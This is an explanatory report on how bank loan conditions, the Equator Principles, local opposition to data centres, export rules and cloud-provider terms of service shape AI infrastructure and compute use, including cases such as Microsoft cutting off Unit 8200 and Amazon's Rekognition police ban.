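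The $23.25 billion loan for the Texas campus is project finance, so any member bank that helped make it had to apply the Equator Principles. The same bank wouldn't have to apply them if it lent Oracle the same amount for general purposes.

### Dakota Access and the 2020 version

In 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and thousands of supporters tried to stop the Dakota Access pipeline from carrying crude oil under the Missouri River near the tribe's reservation. They feared a leak would contaminate the tribe's drinking water, and the tribe argued that the US government hadn't consulted it properly. Thirteen of the 17 banks that financed the pipeline had adopted the Equator Principles.

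This reflected badly on the code, but it doesn't prove that the banks had broken it. The United States was a Designated Country, so the banks could rely largely on American law and permits. The tribe was challenging those permits in court, but the code had no central body to hear its complaints about the banks. Some lenders sold their shares of the loan and some customers closed their accounts, but oil began flowing through the pipeline in 2017.

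That year BankTrack and a coalition of civil-society and Indigenous groups launched a campaign called "Equator Banks, Act!" According to the campaign's page on the Equator Principles, which showed 329 supporting organisations, the coalition wanted member banks to stop financing new fossil-fuel projects and to respect Indigenous peoples' rights "everywhere". That would include rich countries, where members had been relying on local law.

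BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes the campaign as instrumental in starting the revision that began in 2018. BankTrack led the campaign, so it isn't a neutral judge. The members had already revised the code in 2006 and 2013, so they would probably have produced another version around 2020 anyway. The campaign more plausibly influenced that version's content.

The new version took effect on 1 October 2020. It requires banks to consider more than before when a project is in a Designated Country, and it introduced assessments of climate risk and human rights. It also covers more refinancing and more loans to governments. But it doesn't ban financing fossil fuels, and BankTrack concedes that the campaign didn't achieve its aims. If a similar pipeline were proposed today, a tribe could expect the banks to examine the project's effects on human rights more closely, but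 the banks could still finance it.

### Whether members follow the code

In 2020 BankTrack looked for evidence that member banks were enforcing the requirements that borrowers consult affected people and set up a complaints process. It examined 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. For 24 of them it couldn't find evidence that both requirements were being enforced, including 16 for which it found evidence of neither. It then studied nine projects more closely, and affected communities reported that consultation was unsatisfactory and that they couldn't get effective redress.

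BankTrack chose high-risk sectors, so the figures may not apply to wind farms or data centres. A borrower may also have consulted people without leaving a record that BankTrack could find. The same defence is weaker for the complaints process, because villagers are unlikely to use one that a professional watchdog can't find.

BankTrack has long called for greater accountability under the code. In 2019 it joined 79 civil-society organisations and partners in asking for a central accountability body. The IFC has such a body, the CAO, but the banks have never had one. The association that then ran the code said it would consider the idea, but its chair later said it wouldn't happen.

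In the early years, bankers at member banks told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that they resisted outside oversight because they had to protect their clients' confidentiality, banks were too different for one system to suit them all, and no bank had the right to tell another how to run its business. An American banker said the ultimate sanction was a bank's reputation. Members do have their procedures independently reviewed from time to time, and in 2021 the association published its own database of projects, which BankTrack welcomed.

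The argument about reputation would be stronger if the public knew which projects the code is supposed to cover. A bank names a project only if its client agrees, so people often don't know which projects to judge it on. An independent reviewer can look at confidential files, but the reviewer works for the bank and can't hear a community's complaint.

The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the code has helped. *The “equator principles”: a success for voluntary codes?* drew on the disclosures of Barclays and HSBC and on interviews with executives and consultants. It concluded that any environmental benefit may mainly be a by-product of the banks managing their own risk. Such a benefit would still be real, but outsiders would need more detail about individual projects to confirm it.

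There is some evidence that members changed their behaviour. One banker told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that his bank and others had turned down deals that didn't comply. Amiram and colleagues found more environmental covenants in US corporate loans after banks joined, even though many such loans fall outside the code. The code probably changed loan agreements and how banks assess projects, but its effect on the people living near those projects is much less certain.

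### The departures since 2024

The Equator Principles had 60 members by June 2008 and later reached 138. By June 2026 membership had fallen to 126, according to BankTrack, which attributes the fall to many banks, particularly American ones, leaving in 2024. The Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026. More than 12 banks may have left, since others may have joined in the meantime.

The American departures probably had a lot to do with politics. Republican politicians had been attacking large banks for belonging to climate groups and accusing them of jointly boycotting fossil-fuel companies, which could break competition law. The link to politics is an inference from the timing, and it doesn't obviously explain why Nordea left.

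The legal worry shows in how the members now describe the code. They state on their website that each bank decides its own terms independently and that nobody proposes or contemplates a collective boycott of any client, sector or project. The members also dissolved their formal association in 2024, though they kept a steering committee and an office. Banks wanted a shared code largely so that borrowers couldn't escape conditions by switching lenders, but the more openly they coordinate, the greater their legal risk.

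A bank that has left can keep using the same procedures, but it no longer has to report on them or commission the independent review. It may still have to accept the code's conditions when it lends alongside members. A Texas developer whose lead bank has left would still have to comply if it needed members to help fund a $23 billion loan. The developer could avoid the code only by raising all the money from non-members, which is easier now than it was before 2024.

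## How local opposition to data centres becomes a loan condition

A bank that has left the Equator Principles still loses money if it finances a data centre that never opens. Residents can therefore get a lender's attention by making it doubt that the project will receive its permits, even if the lender doesn't care about noise or water.

Residents usually start the process by objecting at a zoning hearing, suing, or voting for a local limit. The local authority then delays or refuses a permit. Without the permit the developer can't build, the tenant pays no rent, and the project company can't repay its loan. A lender that anticipates this will withhold the loan until the developer has its permits and a signed lease.

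### What bankers ask for

In August 2026, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) reported for Reuters in *Crece la oposición en EE.UU. por la construcción de centros de datos* that lenders were examining data-centre loans more closely as local opposition grew. Karen Fang, who runs infrastructure and sustainable finance at Bank of America, told them that she looks mainly at a project's credit quality and its readiness, by which she meant that it had all its permits and the support of local residents.

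Kevin Curtin, who heads investment banking for AI infrastructure at JPMorgan, said arranging the loan was only the start. Before each payment during construction, the developer has to show that the project still meets its covenants and the lenders' monitoring requirements. A source at a private-equity firm said lenders consider public opinion when they assess a project's risk, and that financing still can't go ahead without permits.

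The best example of an actual condition is in the $9.7 billion credit line of CyrusOne, a data-centre operator in Dallas. Morgan Stanley and KKR's capital-markets arm helped arrange the credit line. According to one of the reporters' sources, CyrusOne can use part of it for new construction only if all the permits and leases are in place. Residents oppose a $500 million data centre that CyrusOne plans in Sangamon County, Illinois. Under this condition, CyrusOne couldn't use that part of the credit line to build the data centre if the project still lacked a permit.

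This permit requirement is a binding condition precedent, but the residents of Sangamon County probably didn't cause it. Lenders required permits before paying for construction long before anyone protested about data centres, and the opposition has made that condition harder to satisfy.

Community support differs from a permit because a borrower can't hand over a document that proves it. Fang was describing how she chooses projects, and her remarks don't show that any loan agreement requires local support.

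The loan condition protects residents only as much as the permit does. If the county's permit limits noise to 55 decibels at the property line, a developer that ignores the limit risks trouble with its lenders as well as the county. If the permit doesn't mention noise, the loan condition adds no limit, and residents still have to get one from the local authority.

Local opponents can also stop a project before any bank is involved. In Virginia, residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued over the rezoning for Prince William Digital Gateway, a multibillion-dollar development. In March 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling against the rezoning, and the two developers, QTS and Compass, gave up, according to the University of Florida. A source told Azhar and Bautzer that QTS had never approached lenders about a bank loan for the project.

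### What a delay costs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that opposition will delay the project by 365 days. The expected cost of delay is 0.2 × 365 × $1 million, or $73 million.

The residents ask for quieter fans and a cooling system that uses less water, which would cost $30 million. If agreeing would halve the chance of the delay, the expected cost of the delay would fall by $36.5 million. That is $6.5 million more than the concession would cost, so it is worth making. A bank facing a campaign can use the same rule. In this example, C is $30 million, q is 20%, L is $365 million and r is one half.

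Cutting the chance of delay by one percentage point is worth $3.65 million to the developer, so a $30 million concession has to cut it by at least 8.2 points to be worthwhile. If the developer thinks the residents will sue anyway, and expects the concession to cut the chance by only five points, it will refuse. A residents' association can improve its chances by offering, in writing, not to appeal against the permit if the developer installs the fans.

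A delay could realistically cost a large project $1 million a day. At 6% interest, a developer that has borrowed about $6.1 billion pays that much in interest alone. Early in the project, when the developer has borrowed little, a delay costs much less in interest, but it could still make the developer miss a lease deadline and lose the tenant.

A lender weighs the risk differently because the developer's own investors normally lose money first. A worried lender could ask those investors to put in more equity or promise to cover the cost of delays. Either would protect the loan without reducing the noise from the data centre's fans.

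### How much opposition there is

The most widely used count of blocked and delayed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs, which has tracked local opposition since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The total for all of 2025 was about $156 billion.

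The $130 billion total includes both projects that developers abandoned and projects that were delayed, some perhaps by only a few months. Delayed projects can still go ahead at their full value, so the total isn't the amount lost. Data Center Watch sells the details of individual projects in a separate report, so readers of the free summary can't see how many projects were in each group. They also can't check whether opposition was the main cause, or whether a project had also lost its tenant or power supply.

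In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026), but reached only 843 in the second. That could mean opposition was levelling off, or that developers had stopped proposing projects in hostile places. Opposition was still strong in July, when people held 142 protests in 42 states in one weekend.

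Some local governments now act before anyone has proposed a data centre. The table lists some of the many moratoria in force in November 2026. Most of the entries come from *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

| Place | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| New York State (large "hyperscale" sites only) | One year, from July 2026 | Officials wanted time to write rules |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months, from 30 June 2026 | Officials wanted time to write rules |
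| Superior, Wisconsin | One year, from 16 June 2026 | Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring city |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months, from 3 August 2026 | Developers had approached nearby towns |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Until the end of 2031 | Limited local water |

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters chose new limits in 40 of them, but that many of these limits last only for a set period, such as 180 days, or apply only above a certain size. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least 33 places that voted to keep data centres out, and at least six that specifically banned construction. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that every measure except one in Harwood,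 North Dakota, banned data centres or halted all planned ones, which seems too strong.

The most common size limit was 25 megawatts of electrical demand. A small data centre for a hospital or a bank could fit under that, but for an AI developer it is in practice a ban, because the largest cloud and AI sites typically need between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt.

### Lenders after the November vote

Within a week of the election, some banks that had recently been competing to fund AI deals were reluctant to lend, even when a company such as Google guaranteed the debt, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The investment firm Baird thought construction delays or moratoria could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave.

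The voters were only partly responsible for this. Reuters mainly blamed a fall in technology shares and said the election added to the worry. A lawyer who works on such deals said that debt investors' books were full. Banks had also been trying to sell data-centre loans for months before the vote, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

The more lasting effect of local opposition may be on contracts. Lenders were checking the deadlines for opening a data centre and the terms on which a large tenant could reduce or end its commitment. A moratorium matters a great deal to a lender if the tenant can leave when the building is late. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise lenders to ask whether their loan documents allow for the risk of losing local approval. A lender can respond by requiring the developer to settle with its neighbours,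 or it can simply make someone else pay for the delay.

### The Equator Principles' data-centre guidance

Banks that still belong to the Equator Principles have more detailed guidance on applying the code to data centres. The engineering firm Arup wrote it, and the organisation released it in May 2026 and announced the public version in June, according to its notice (Equator Principles (2026)).

According to its disclaimer, the guidance creates no new requirements and, like the code itself, gives outsiders no rights. Its advice binds a developer only if the bank writes it into the loan agreement.

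In the Equator Principles (2026) guidance, Arup advises banks to begin by assuming that a data centre's effects could be significant, until the client provides information showing otherwise. It then lists what to look for:

- **Energy.** Banks should ask how efficiently the site uses electricity, how much carbon the local grid emits, and whether the site needs power the grid can't supply.
- **Water.** Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water, which may have to be almost as clean as drinking water. Banks should ask whether the area is already short of it.
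- **Gas.** Developers often can't wait for a grid connection, so they install gas generators. A new fossil-fuel plant that supplies the site's everyday power is one sign that a project belongs in Category A.
- **Public opposition.** Banks should find out whether people have objected or are likely to, how the developer has responded, and what process exists for dealing with complaints.

The advice on opposition stops there. Arup doesn't recommend that banks refuse a project most residents oppose, or that they require the residents' consent.

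The guidance has more practical force on "associated facilities". These are facilities that the loan doesn't pay for, that the project can't work without, and that nobody would have built or expanded if not for the project. A gas plant that a utility builds to supply one data centre would usually count. The bank then has to consider the plant's exhaust when it assesses the data centre, and the developer can't avoid this by having another company own the plant.

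Arup also questions how far banks can rely on local law in Designated Countries such as the United States. Rules for data centres are often still being developed, so Arup recommends that banks look especially closely at whether the IFC Performance Standards could help with risks that local law does not cover.

In a hypothetical example from the guidance, a developer is building ten data centres with a total capacity of about one gigawatt in a dry part of a Designated Country. Gas plants will supply the power for the first three years. The developer hasn't consulted anyone, and national law doesn't require a full environmental and social assessment. Arup puts the project in Category A, so the developer has to carry out the assessment anyway. Arup also tells the bank to prioritise consultation and to check for a plan to protect the local water supply and a complaints process that covers water.

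The Texas campus will also have ten data centres in a Designated Country, though its water and power arrangements may differ. The example is less encouraging in that construction has already begun, and Arup explains elsewhere that a bank has the most influence while the developer is still choosing the site and the design. By the time the bank assesses the project, the residents could probably get better monitoring, but not a different location.

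### The borrower and its tenant

In many projects the borrower is a landlord that constructs the building. The tenant installs and runs the computers, so it largely determines how much electricity and cooling the site needs, but the bank has a contract only with the landlord.

Arup suggests that banks check the lease for environmental duties, performance targets, penalties for missing them, audit rights and regular reporting. A bank could make a lease with these terms a condition precedent to the loan. This would work best before the tenant signs. Afterwards, the landlord would have to persuade the tenant to accept new duties, and a landlord whose only tenant is the size of Oracle isn't in a strong position to insist.

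Leasing also affects what the public learns about a data centre's emissions. The code requires borrowers to count emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they buy, but lets them leave out other companies' emissions. If the tenant controls the computers, the emissions from its electricity may fall into that last category. According to the guidance, electricity can account for up to 80% of a data centre's lifetime emissions before allowing for renewable energy or offsets, so a landlord could follow the code and still omit most of its building's emissions.

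Arup pays much less attention to what the tenant does with the computers. Section 3.8.5 mentions risks to privacy and free expression, for instance where a government can intercept data or shut down networks. But Arup notes that data-centre operators usually don't control what their customers do. It leaves each bank to assess a data centre's intended purpose "on a case‑by‑case basis", under the bank's own list of excluded or sensitive activities.

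One member could therefore refuse to finance a data centre that an intelligence agency plans to use for mass surveillance, while another member lent to the same project, and neither would be breaking the code. The members did at least acknowledge that banks should consider a project's purpose, so campaigners can ask each bank whether its list covers surveillance or the training of dangerous AI models.

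### Agreements with the community

Residents may do better with their own agreement. Developers sometimes sign a community benefits agreement, in which they promise money, jobs or limits on noise in return for local support. If the agreement is a binding contract, the local government or group that signed it can sue when the developer breaks a promise.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for the data-centre campus that Related Digital is building for Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled in October through a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. The order limits noise, requires a cooling system that reuses its water, and commits the developer to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

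These terms are a binding obligation the developer owes the township, which can take a breach to court, and the court can punish disobedience. But the neighbours aren't parties to the settlement, so they depend on the township to enforce it, and the township and the developer could agree to change the terms.

The township was also under pressure to settle, because a small local government has to pay lawyers to defend its decision and may lose. Prince William County, Virginia, spent more than $1.7 million defending a rezoning that allowed data centres. The Michigan developer had more to gain than the township from a quick settlement, since a year's delay to its $16 billion campus would have been very expensive, but it settled for less than a tenth of 1% of the project's cost. Some residents still opposed the campus.

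A judgment like this can also become a condition of the borrower's loans, because loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey court orders as well as statutes. A serious breach of the judgment could then put the debt in default. Bank of America advised Related Digital on its financing, and any lender or bond investor had good reason to read the judgment. The financing documents aren't public, so it isn't clear whether they mention the judgment.

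### Demands addressed to the lenders

The dispute over xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, seems well suited to a campaign against lenders. Capital B traces much of today's national opposition to data centres to Black-led groups in Memphis, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, which challenged the site's pollution and the lack of public oversight. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed a great deal of outside money to build so quickly, and in 2025 Morgan Stanley arranged about $5 billion of debt for it.

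Yet the groups' best-known demands were that xAI stop polluting and that regulators enforce the law. There is little sign of a sustained campaign to make Morgan Stanley or the investors who bought the debt attach conditions to the money, and no sign that any of them did.

Tom's Hardware reported that 59 gas turbines without permits powered Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in the area, and released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi. If a lender had made every payment depend on valid air permits, it would have had to withhold the money or knowingly waive the condition. But investors in company-wide debt don't usually approve payments for individual sites, and the Equator Principles don't cover most such debt. The company may already have all the money by the time residents discover the turbines.

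Campaigners could also be missing a large group of potential supporters. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey that Fortune (2026) reported. The other 92% can't vote on a distant town's zoning, and many would have no standing to sue over its permits. They could still close an account at JPMorgan, which helped arrange $12.3 billion in bonds for a Meta data centre in El Paso, Texas, that some residents oppose. Earlier campaigns moved deposits over climate change and guns, but nobody has shown that customers feel strongly enough about another town's water supply to leave a bank over it.

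### Safer data centres, or data centres somewhere else

The bankers told Azhar and Bautzer that they favour states that are friendlier to data centres. A developer in a hostile county can therefore either make its project safer or move it to a county that asks for less.

In the invented example, the developer could easily gain more by moving than by improving the data centre. Suppose moving to a second county would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of a year's delay from 20% to 5%. The expected cost of delay would fall by $54.75 million, leaving the developer $34.75 million better off. Quieter fans and better cooling would leave it only $6.5 million better off, so it moves and installs the original fans in the second county, where residents hear the noise instead of those in the first.

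The developer will stay and make the concession only if moving would cost more than $48.25 million. It often will, because a large grid connection can take years to get and a developer that has one will be reluctant to give it up. Residents therefore have the most bargaining power where a site has something scarce, such as a grid connection, and the least where the developer has only bought an option on the land.

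Developers are also finding it harder to move projects elsewhere as opposition spreads. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states. Even Texas, an industry favourite, ordered a pause in grid connections and an audit of data-centre projects in the summer of 2026. If most places impose similar conditions, developers have less reason to move, much as a shared code gives borrowers less reason to switch banks. But a developer needs only one willing town for each project and can also look abroad.

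A project may only have to move a short distance to escape local limits. Superior adopted its moratorium because of a Google data centre proposed in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line from Memphis, in Southaven, Mississippi. A former power plant made that site convenient, so avoiding Tennessee's regulators may not have been the reason. Either way, a stricter permit in Memphis wouldn't have covered those turbines.

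Some concessions replace one harm with another. Residents often worry that a data centre will raise their electricity bills, and developers have responded by offering to generate their own power. That may protect the bills, but the generators usually burn gas, and people living nearby breathe the exhaust.

The public evidence doesn't show which outcome is more common. To find out, someone would have to follow the projects that Data Center Watch counted in early 2026 and record which ones developers cancelled, moved or redesigned, and what the new permits required. The reports Data Center Watch sells may contain much of this information, but its free totals don't distinguish a project that returned with half the water use from one that reopened unchanged in the next county.

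New York's moratorium stops new data centre projects but doesn't affect the loans and bonds already financing the build-out, according to Pape (2026) in *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets*. State law also often protects existing approvals from new local limits. According to the National Law Review, approved and operating sites are likely to become more valuable, and their owners may charge higher rents, because they will face fewer new competitors. A local vote against new data centres could therefore increase the earnings of an owner whose generators already disturb the neighbours.

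## Conditions on the use of cloud computing

A compute provider can set conditions on what its customers do because it signs a contract with each one, bills them and can switch off their service. It also knows who they are, which people living near a data centre usually can't find out. How well the conditions protect people depends largely on whether the provider can tell when a customer breaks them.

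### What a provider can require and what it can see

Before signing a contract, a cloud provider can ask customers who they are, who owns them and what they plan to use the computing for, and can refuse their business based on the answers. Large providers' terms of service also forbid certain uses. Microsoft's terms prohibit all customers of Azure, its cloud service, from using it for mass surveillance of civilians. The people under surveillance can't enforce these terms because they aren't parties to the contract.

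Once the service starts, the provider knows how much computing and storage the customer uses, because it bills for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use such information to tell whether a customer is training a large AI model or running a finished one. The information wouldn't show what data the customer trained the model on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. To learn that today, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

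Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they are technically able to. Hospitals and newspapers have good reason to want that promise, but it makes a ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce, because a huge archive of intercepted phone calls can look much like one of films on a storage bill.

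### Proposals to make providers check

Heim and colleagues want governments to give providers legal duties, and propose four roles for them:

- **Securer.** The provider protects AI models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper.** It keeps basic information, such as which customer used how much computing.
- **Verifier.** It checks who its customers are and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run is large enough that the developer must report it.
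- **Enforcer.** It limits or cuts off customers who break the rules, for example by refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence.

Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that run their own data centres, so that an AI developer couldn't avoid the duties by calling its computing internal.

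An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), worked out the record-keeping part in more detail. It borrowed the idea from banking, where banks have to verify clients' identities before serving them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had already called for a similar scheme in AI. Under the proposal, providers would identify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records on them, look for fraud and report any who match a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could also order a provider to deny service to a customer.

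The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which a provider can estimate from its bills. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the customer gets 40% of that in practice. The total is:

40,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which this run would exceed. But if the customer split the work evenly between two providers, each would see only about 6 × 10^25 operations and neither would report it. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information to catch evasion. They also ask the government for guidance on competition law, which can make it risky for rivals to exchange details about customers.

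One advantage of controlling rented computing is that the provider can shut it off at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after exporting it. But under the scheme, a provider would learn only who the customer is and how much computing it uses, not what the customer does with it. An intelligence agency that rented computing under its own name to store intercepted calls would pass the identity check.

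### What US law requires

President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make US providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the spring of 2026, providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Companies in China could therefore rent advanced American chips that they weren't allowed to buy. Reuters found in Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University had been using Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Tan describes a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

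In November 2026 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), issued an interim final rule targeting remote access to GPUs. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers renters whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power, or about 760 H100s. The computing INF Tech reportedly used would be well over that limit.

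The rule can also apply to chips already in place. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later starts renting to a covered company needs permission. Data centres already renting to one have 90 days to get a licence.

The agency makes chip sellers responsible for what they could have found out. It expects a seller to get the data centre's records of its customer checks. If the data centre doesn't supply enough information, the agency presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem first, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to check its customers.

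Chip sellers may also go further than the law. Nvidia indicated that it wouldn't sell to customers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that renting out computing wasn't an export. Yet the agency now claims that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The agency had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it clear power over cloud services, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell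 & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate hadn't passed it by mid-November.

Even if the rule survives, it applies to customers according to where they are based. It doesn't stop a French or American company from renting computing power for mass surveillance, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether an AI model is safe. For most harmful uses, the only condition on a cloud customer is still the provider's terms of service.

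### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced one of those terms against the Israeli military in 2025, after an earlier review found no breach. That February, the Associated Press reported that the military's use of commercial AI had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Some Microsoft workers were already campaigning against the company's Israeli military contracts under the name No Azure for Apartheid.

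In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* reported that the announcement appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

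On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked documents described a plan to store "a million calls an hour", according to Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch*. Sources in the unit said the army had used the recordings to help identify bombing targets.

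Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Protesters interrupted speeches by Microsoft executives and entered Smith's office that month. The company fired two of them, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. They had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and hadn't opened any of the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

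Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance in May. By September, outsiders had made specific allegations, which investigators used to decide where to look in the company's records. Without those allegations, Microsoft would probably not have found the problem, since it had recently searched and missed it.

The protests' contribution is harder to judge. Months of protest before August hadn't led Microsoft to cut off any service, so protest alone wasn't enough. But Smith announced the decision in a memo to employees and began by acknowledging that many of them cared about the subject. If they hadn't cared, Microsoft might have reviewed the Guardian's claims more slowly or accepted the ministry's explanation.

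Microsoft's decision may have done little for the people whose calls the army recorded. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Its sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the newspaper's questions. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's decision changed which company stored the recordings but didn't end the surveillance.

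Microsoft also kept the rest of the contract. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step, and the organisation joined other rights groups in asking Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israeli authorities. No Azure for Apartheid complained in May 2026 that the company was still supplying the military with cloud and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation.

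In the same document, Microsoft says it is revising how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them, and will reconsider its policies when circumstances change, for example when a war starts. It says it will also review how it oversees employees with foreign security clearances, and give staff more guidance on acceptable uses. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

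The review before signing could matter most, because Microsoft can still refuse the contract at that point, much as a lender can refuse a loan. A ministry that had to describe its project in advance would have to disclose the surveillance or lie about it. The anonymous channel might alert Microsoft to problems sooner, but Microsoft could still decide not to act. None of the changes would let Microsoft look at what a customer stores.

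Microsoft hasn't published Covington's full findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the investigation left open exactly what data the army stored and how the army used it. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention that the head of its Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after an inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the ministry.

### When the customer writes the terms

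Microsoft could enforce its standard terms because the ministry had accepted them. Google and Amazon reportedly gave Israel very different terms. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply the Israeli government with cloud services. Microsoft had also bid for the contract.

In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed Unit 8200's archive reported on Israeli finance ministry documents about Nimbus. According to the documents, Google and Amazon would face financial penalties and legal action if they suspended or restricted the government's use of their services, which they may not do even if that use breaks their usual terms. The companies also reportedly agreed to use coded payments to alert Israel when a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over its data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

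The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check its exact wording. Google has said Nimbus isn't directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But if the reports are right, Google might not be able to do much about any such work it discovered.

Workers at Google and Amazon have protested against Nimbus for years. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California, and the company fired about 50 people. Neither company has withdrawn. Workers who ask Amazon to do what Microsoft did may be asking it to break a contract, which would make the demand far more expensive to accept. They would have a better chance before the companies sign or renew a contract. The first term of the Nimbus contract reportedly lasts seven years, so that chance may come around 2028.

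A large customer can have a safeguard removed, just as a large borrower can refuse a covenant. Google's public pledge not to build AI for weapons can't replace a removed safeguard, since the company dropped the pledge in 2025. A law forbidding providers to support mass surveillance could override the contract, but neither Israel nor the United States has passed one.

### Amazon's halt on police face recognition

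Amazon has restricted a government use of its technology before. AWS sells Rekognition, which can compare a photograph of a face with a database of faces. In May 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon was marketing it to police. Two months later, the ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting. Some employees and shareholders asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, but a 2019 shareholder resolution to stop sales to governments won only about 2% of the vote.

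On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial-recognition service, Rekognition. IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the facial-recognition business. In 2021 Amazon extended its ban until further notice.

Unlike Microsoft's decision, Amazon's halt applied to all police forces, whether or not anyone had shown that they had misused the service. This made it much easier to check, because Amazon could establish whether a customer was a police department without examining its files. Amazon later wrote the halt into its service terms, where it covers the comparison of faces by police departments in criminal investigations. It does not cover other uses or other agencies. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition to review images and video. The halt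 would cover that project only if the FBI counted as a police department and was comparing faces.
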